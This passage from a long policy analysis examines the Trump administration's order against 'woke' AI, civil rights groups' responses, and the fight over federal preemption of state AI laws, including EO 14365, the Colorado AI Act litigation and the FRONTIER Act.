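The order is also plainly aimed at DEI. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said of the ideologies it targets that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He also wrote that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he referred them to the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, according to FIPA's *Trump's order to block woke AI in government*.

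The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Axios that neutrality is "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Its vice president of policy, Samir Jain, told Jewish World Review that the order itself isn't neutral, because it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. The order's list does include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, with no conservative counterpart. As written, though, the ban on favoring dogmas would also apply to a model that leaned right.

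Some free-market groups share the doubts about neutrality. FIPA reports that Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center called it "really just unworkable". The R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* describes neutrality as a worthy goal that doesn't translate into enforceable policy.

Neutrality is technically difficult because every model reflects choices about which texts to train it on and which answers to reward. Hickok points out that a model amplifies the most common views in its data. A developer who makes no corrections therefore gets a model that leans toward those views rather than a neutral one.

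Some bias is still measurable. OMB suggests "prompt pairs", in which a tester sends a model two versions of a request that differ only in one detail, such as the political party mentioned, and compares the answers. This test would catch the order's second example, in which a model praised some races but refused to praise another. It can't be used to decide how a model should answer a question such as whether systemic racism affects policing, where people disagree about both the facts and the terms. The order is therefore much easier to apply to uneven treatment than to the concepts it lists as suspect, most of which are contested.

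### The Center's statement

Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, senior director of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, responded to the plan and the order the day they came out, in the Center's statement *Responds to Administration's AI Procurement Executive Order and Action Plan*. "There is no such thing as woke AI," she began. She said AI either discriminates or "actually works for real people".

This is a poor answer to the order's examples. A chatbot that changes the race of the Founding Fathers doesn't work for someone who wants an accurate picture, so it fails her own test. Her case would have been much stronger if she had argued that these are ordinary accuracy problems, and that calling them "woke" doesn't help anyone fix them.

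Her second claim is that biased AI is a faulty product, and so not innovative. This is convincing when the bias comes from a mistake. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* reports, for example, that researchers reduced the bias of the spending-based health care algorithm by 84% when they gave it better measures of health. But a biased model can still be good enough for its owner. A lender can profit from a model that turns away reliable borrowers and never learn that they would have repaid, while those borrowers bear most of the harm.

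The third claim, that the order is "a license to discriminate for profit", depends on biased AI sometimes being profitable, since companies would otherwise have no use for a license. But the phrase is wrong as a description of the order, which changes no civil rights law and lists discrimination by race or sex among the things it opposes.

The order also doesn't cover most of what she was worried about. Her examples were worse and more expensive health care, denied home loans, and qualified candidates losing out on jobs. Private companies make most of these decisions, usually with predictive AI, while the order covers language models that agencies buy. She didn't mention the withdrawal of the disparate impact rules, which had begun three months earlier and does far more than the order to produce those harms.

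There is some overlap, because employers can use LLMs to screen résumés. OMB applies the principles to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it. An agency that let an LLM decide which job applicants to reject would also have to follow the April 2025 rules on testing high-impact AI.

A stronger complaint is that the order could discourage developers from correcting bias. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Statement on the Trump Administration's AI Plan and Executive Orders* (2025) opposes the order on these grounds, arguing that DEI principles help remove bias that models pick up from their training data. For example, a developer might retrain a model after finding that it ranks résumés lower when they carry names common among Black applicants. A hostile official might call that manipulation in favor of DEI, and the developer could end up paying to remove the model. OMB's memo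 makes this less likely, since agencies may ask vendors for the results of their bias tests. But because the order is vague, a cautious company might still avoid correcting bias.

NFHA viewed the plan more favorably than the Center did. Montoya-Boyer praised no part of it, while NFHA commended the parts on consumer protection, worker training and energy supply but opposed any attempt to override state AI laws.

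According to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, she also expected the order to have "massive influence in the industry" because technology companies were "already capitulating" to the administration. The coalition made the same argument about federal buying power in January, but here it applies to a rule the coalition dislikes. The argument is more convincing for chatbots than it was for insurers' software, since the same underlying model often serves both agencies and the public. However, a developer could write a separate system prompt for government customers and leave everyone else's version unchanged.

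The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* warns that federal AI tools may leave out systemic racism or racial disparities unless a user specifically asks about them. This harm fits the order better than home loans do. For instance, an agency employee who asked a chatbot to summarize research on maternal deaths might get an answer that omitted the differences by race. The truth-seeking principle should count against such an omission, but a developer worried about the neutrality principle might still decide that it is safer to leave those differences out.

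### Did the plan remove "any federal safeguards"?

Montoya-Boyer said the plan recommends "removing any federal safeguards against misinformation, discrimination, or climate impacts". This goes well beyond the plan's text. The NIST framework is voluntary, so deleting words from it would not legalize anything. The plan doesn't list "discrimination" or "bias" among the words to delete, although NIST could cut material on both if it read "DEI" broadly.

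Changes to the framework could still have practical effects because other agencies build on it. In its March 2026 draft, GSA asked for documents consistent with the framework, and the June version still based its definitions of vendors' roles on the 2023 edition, according to Crowell & Moring.

Another part of the plan supports her claim better. It tells the Federal Trade Commission to review its past orders and settlements, which bind the companies they name, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also asks agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Both recommendations could remove protections, depending on what officials consider a burden.

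The coalition took a milder position three months later. The plan had recommended asking the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the coalition was the second of more than 30 groups to sign the National Fair Housing Alliance's reply, *Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The signatories welcomed OMB's April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI as a sign of the administration's "continued support for trustworthy AI", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove every safeguard. They also asked the government to make human oversight and an appeals process conditions of federal contracts. The coalition therefore accepts the use of federal purchasing power to shape AI but disagrees with Trump about the conditions.

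### The Innovation Framework

Montoya-Boyer told companies that they didn't have to wait for the federal government and could follow the Center's standard, the Innovation Framework of May 2025. The Center had developed it with input from AI companies and civil rights groups. Its four values are designing for civil and human rights from the start, treating AI as a tool and not the solution, keeping humans integral, and making innovation sustainable. Ten "pillars" apply these values across four stages of a product's life.

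A company building a résumé-screening tool would first ask whether AI suits the task. It would define the tool's purpose, refuse to license it for other uses, and consider early on how it might affect groups at higher risk, such as disabled applicants. During design, it would consult people from those groups and pay them for their time.

Four of the ten pillars apply to training and development. The company would document its work and give outside auditors access, use data that represents the people it will screen, collect no more personal data than it needs, and test for unjustified differences between groups. It would need people's opt-in consent before training on their private data. If it couldn't reduce a harm, it should move to shut the system down. After launch, it would go back to the people it consulted, make someone responsible for pausing or correcting the tool, offer recourse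 to anyone harmed, and keep monitoring the results.

The Center for Civil Rights and Technology and the White House disagree most directly about how developers should shape a model's values. The Center presents Anthropic's "constitutional" training, which means writing down principles and training the model to follow them, as good practice. FIPA reports that Rufo said he had helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems". Publishing a constitution could still help a vendor under the order, because disclosure is one way to comply.

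Tech Brew's *A new AI development framework puts civil rights first* described the Innovation Framework as an attempt to fill a gap in federal standards. The framework is not yet much of a substitute for such standards, because it doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable and nobody certifies that a company has followed it. The Center calls it a first step and plans to add assessment tools.

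There is little evidence that companies have adopted the Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Innovation Framework. The framework's case studies describe work that companies were already doing. Airbnb, for example, began measuring racial gaps in booking success in 2020, years before the Center published its advice. That year, Black guests succeeded 91.4% of the time and white guests 94.1%. By 2023, every group was above 94%, though gaps remained. This is a good argument for monitoring, but not evidence that Airbnb adopted the framework. In its launch announcement, the Center said that leading AI developers had contributed to the framework, but it named no company that had agreed to follow it.

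## The campaign against federal blocks on state AI laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so most new AI rules have come from the states. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block these rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On May 22, the House passed H.R. 1, Trump's tax and budget bill, with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI or "automated decision systems". The Senate Commerce Committee changed the text on June 5 so that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money.

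### The ten-year moratorium

On June 12, The Leadership Conference and 59 other organizations asked senators to delete the moratorium, saying it "cannot be saved through edits". They listed state laws that the moratorium could block. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and six of the seven known cases of misidentification by such systems involved Black people. Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI.

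The groups also warned that the ban could stop states from applying ordinary civil rights and consumer law to AI. That is a plausible reading of a ban on "otherwise regulating" automated decisions. But their claim that the ban could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws" is overstated, since a law against selling customer lists, for example, need not involve AI.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then offered a compromise. The Leadership Conference opposed it on June 30 because it would still have blocked state civil rights and child protection laws. The same day, in *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*, the coalition backed an amendment to strike the moratorium and said it would count the vote in its ratings of senators. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had put her name on both amendments. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July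 1 to strike the moratorium.

The coalition deserves only part of the credit for the ban's defeat. National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025) reports that 260 state lawmakers from both parties had written to Congress against the ban. Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also written in opposition. The National Conference of State Legislatures repeated its opposition in late June (NCSL, 2025). Republican opponents probably mattered most, because Republicans controlled the Senate and the ban was in their own bill. The vote margin also exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption, since even Cruz voted to strike the ban after the compromise collapsed.

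Supporters soon tried again. In September, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on a national AI strategy, and The Leadership Conference (2025) submitted a letter from Montoya-Boyer. She compared AI rules to car safety requirements, which she said had built trust in American products without stifling innovation. She asked Congress to require assessments of AI used in important decisions, notice to the people affected, a way to seek redress, privacy protections and independent audits.

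Congressional leaders then tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Eight civil rights leaders, including Wiley, said in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law that the proposed language would also stop states from enforcing existing laws. That attempt failed too.

### What Executive Order 14365 does

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order gives federal agencies several ways to pressure states.

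The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It can argue, for instance, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Secretary of Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

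Two of the other tools depend on that list. States on it would lose only "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, and only as far as federal law allows. The Federal Communications Commission would have to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules, with a 90-day deadline that starts when the Commerce Department publishes the list.

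Trump also told agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state with a conflicting law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. These instructions went further than the Action Plan, which had recommended only that agencies take a state's AI rules into account when awarding funds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Two White House advisers had to draft legislation for a national framework.

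The draft legislation could not override lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or state governments' purchasing and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the legislation. The order does not stop the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one, so Wiley had good reason to call the exceptions "hollow".

### The theory about false outputs

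The order names one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and says the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those used for mortgages, college admissions and hiring. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take "reasonable care" against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. It also required disclosures and gave people a chance to appeal a decision to a human.

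For example, the theory could apply to a lender whose model correctly predicts that 20% of applicants in one group will default and 10% in another. If the lender lowers the first figure to 10% because it fears liability, the model becomes less accurate.

Leah Frazier, a civil rights lawyer at the Lawyers' Committee, answered the theory a week after the order in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (2025). She argues that a prediction about a person isn't true or false when a model makes it. Nobody can know in advance whether a tenant labeled "high risk" will default. This only partly answers the theory, because a thousand scores can be compared with what happened later, and a lender that changed its scores as in the example would do worse on that comparison.

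Her other answer, that Colorado's act never required anyone to change an output, is much better. The lender could take reasonable care by testing its model and looking for a less discriminatory alternative. Frazier also points out that facial analysis, where outputs can be true or false, is one of the clearest cases of bias. A study of three commercial systems that classify people's gender found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Fixing that gap would make the outputs more truthful. The administration's theory therefore treats one bad way to comply, which some nervous companies might choose, as what the law requires.

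### Wiley's response and the case for one national rule

On the afternoon of December 11, before Trump signed the order, the coalition held a press briefing with Democratic attorneys general Letitia James of New York and Matthew Platkin of New Jersey. Wiley then issued a statement accusing the administration of "bullying state and local governments" and predicting that its approach "won't stand up in court", The Leadership Conference reported.

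The civil rights leaders' joint statement contains more of the legal argument. They wrote that only an act of Congress can properly preempt state law, and that Trump implicitly admitted this by asking for legislation. The first claim is slightly too strong, because agency regulations can also preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power. But they were right that a president can't preempt state law alone.

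The administration's practical argument deserves more attention than Wiley gave it. According to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*, the White House pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and said they were creating a patchwork of requirements. Many bills never become law, so the number overstates the problem, but the problem is real. A startup that sells one hiring tool to employers in 20 states might face a yearly bias audit in one state and an appeals process in another, with each state defining the covered decisions differently. A large competitor can spread the legal costs over thousands of customers, but the startup may build to the strictest state's rules, which would then effectively apply in the other 19.

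This is a good argument for a single national rule, but neither the moratorium nor the order contained one. Wiley replied that the coalition would not accept any block on state and local rules as long as there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". That is a fair description of rules made for AI, such as mandatory testing or notice, but taken literally it leaves out Title VII and the other civil rights laws that the coalition itself says still apply to algorithms.

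Her reply also seems to allow for a deal in which Congress passes strong protections and states give up some of their own. In September 2025, Montoya-Boyer had similarly objected to replacing state laws with "weaker federal ones". But by July 2026 the coalition was asking for no preemption at all, which would leave the startup with 20 sets of rules no matter how good the federal law was.

### The order's first year

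Wiley's prediction is still untested. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) still left open whether the Task Force or the FTC would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

The closest thing to a test came in Colorado, where Musk's xAI sued over the state's AI Act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting algorithms meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". The second argument is stronger, since the exemption openly favors some kinds of unequal treatment, though a court could strike out the exemption and keep the rest of the act.

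Neither argument depends on Trump's order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint did not raise the act's effects on other states and its press statement did not mention the Task Force. A government win would therefore have provided little evidence about whether the order's own theories are sound.

Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court for a pause because state legislators were considering a new law. He also promised not to enforce the existing act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it (StateScoop, 2026). On April 27, a magistrate judge barred penalties for violations occurring up to two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*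 (2026).

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law keeps requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). These requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

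In Colorado, discrimination by these systems is still illegal if older laws forbid it. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) explains that the new law uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as its standard. Part of the protection therefore depends on federal rules that the administration has been withdrawing.

Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and the replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so federal pressure does not fully explain the change. Still, the replacement removed the central duty the administration objected to, without the administration having to win in court. Wiley focused on whether the order was legal and missed this possibility.

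Federal agencies were slower. Jenner & Block found that by late April the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of state laws, so the tools that depended on it couldn't be used. The FTC issued only a proposal, on July 1, almost four months late. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC reasons that such a law may push companies to suppress accurate outputs to avoid disparate impact liability, which would deceive customers who expect accurate answers.

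The coalition and seven other groups signed the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment opposing the proposal. The signatories objected that the FTC cited no case of a consumer deceived because a company had followed a state AI law. They also argued that a company that calls its product "helpful" isn't promising that the product ignores the law. Both points are convincing. Their claim that AI systems "cannot reliably forecast human behavior" is weaker, because predictions can be unreliable about individuals and still be useful to a lender with thousands of customers.

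The FTC accepts in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. A company that tells customers it adjusts its model to follow Colorado law could then obey both the state and the FTC, which leaves little conflict for preemption to resolve.

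### The bills in Congress

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress to replace state AI laws with one federal rule. The framework has no legal force. *Trump's AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation Over Regulation* (Urwin, 2026) lists its six areas: children, local communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, and education and job training. Discrimination isn't one of them, so the framework doesn't offer the safeguards that Wiley had complained were missing.

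In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill to set federal AI rules. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A state could probably still regulate an employer that uses a hiring model, but perhaps not the company that trained it. This matters to the coalition, which wants developers to be liable too.

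The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also focuses on developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, such as those against discrimination, and regulate the businesses that use AI. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would also preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of such a version passing there.

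Floor preemption would resolve much of the coalition's objection, but the bill would do little about discrimination. It would also leave courts to decide which state laws are "more protective" and whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer.

### What the coalition wants instead

In her December 2025 statement, Wiley named the AI Civil Rights Act, which members of Congress had just reintroduced, as the kind of federal law she wanted. The bill would prohibit discrimination, including disparate impact, by algorithms used in important decisions about people's lives, and require companies to evaluate those algorithms before and after deploying them. Frazier says it would not require anyone to change a model's outputs.

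The coalition set out its demands more fully on July 16, 2026, in the *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission*, which 29 other organizations signed. They advised the commission to "Just say no" to preemption. They asked for mandatory bias testing and independent audits in housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. They also wanted people to be able to sue, and the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce the law.

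The most important request is for Congress to write disparate impact liability into law for both developers and the companies that use their systems. This would answer the administration's best legal argument on lending, that the credit statute lacks the wording needed for such liability. The right to sue also matters because the FTC has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, so a law that relied on the agency alone might do nothing under this administration.

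The coalition also told House Democrats in a letter that the public supports its position. It cited a poll by its Center for Civil Rights and Technology and the firm Voss Research and Strategy, in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The result is hard to judge because the letter doesn't include the sample size, dates or exact question. Few people are likely to oppose such a requirement unless the pollster mentions a drawback. The requirement is also stricter than current law, which puts the first burden of proof on the plaintiff. The poll suggests that the goal is popular, but it doesn't show that voters would reject a national standard.

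While Congress debates, the Center has also appealed to companies. In September 2026 it published essays by Akinwumi, Charlotte Burrows and colleagues in *Our Tech, Our Future*, which give the writers' own views. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, advises employers to question AI vendors before buying, test a tool on their own data, and keep monitoring it. The advice is sensible, but as Bains pointed out, a company that faces no disparate impact liability may be safer not checking its tools for discrimination.
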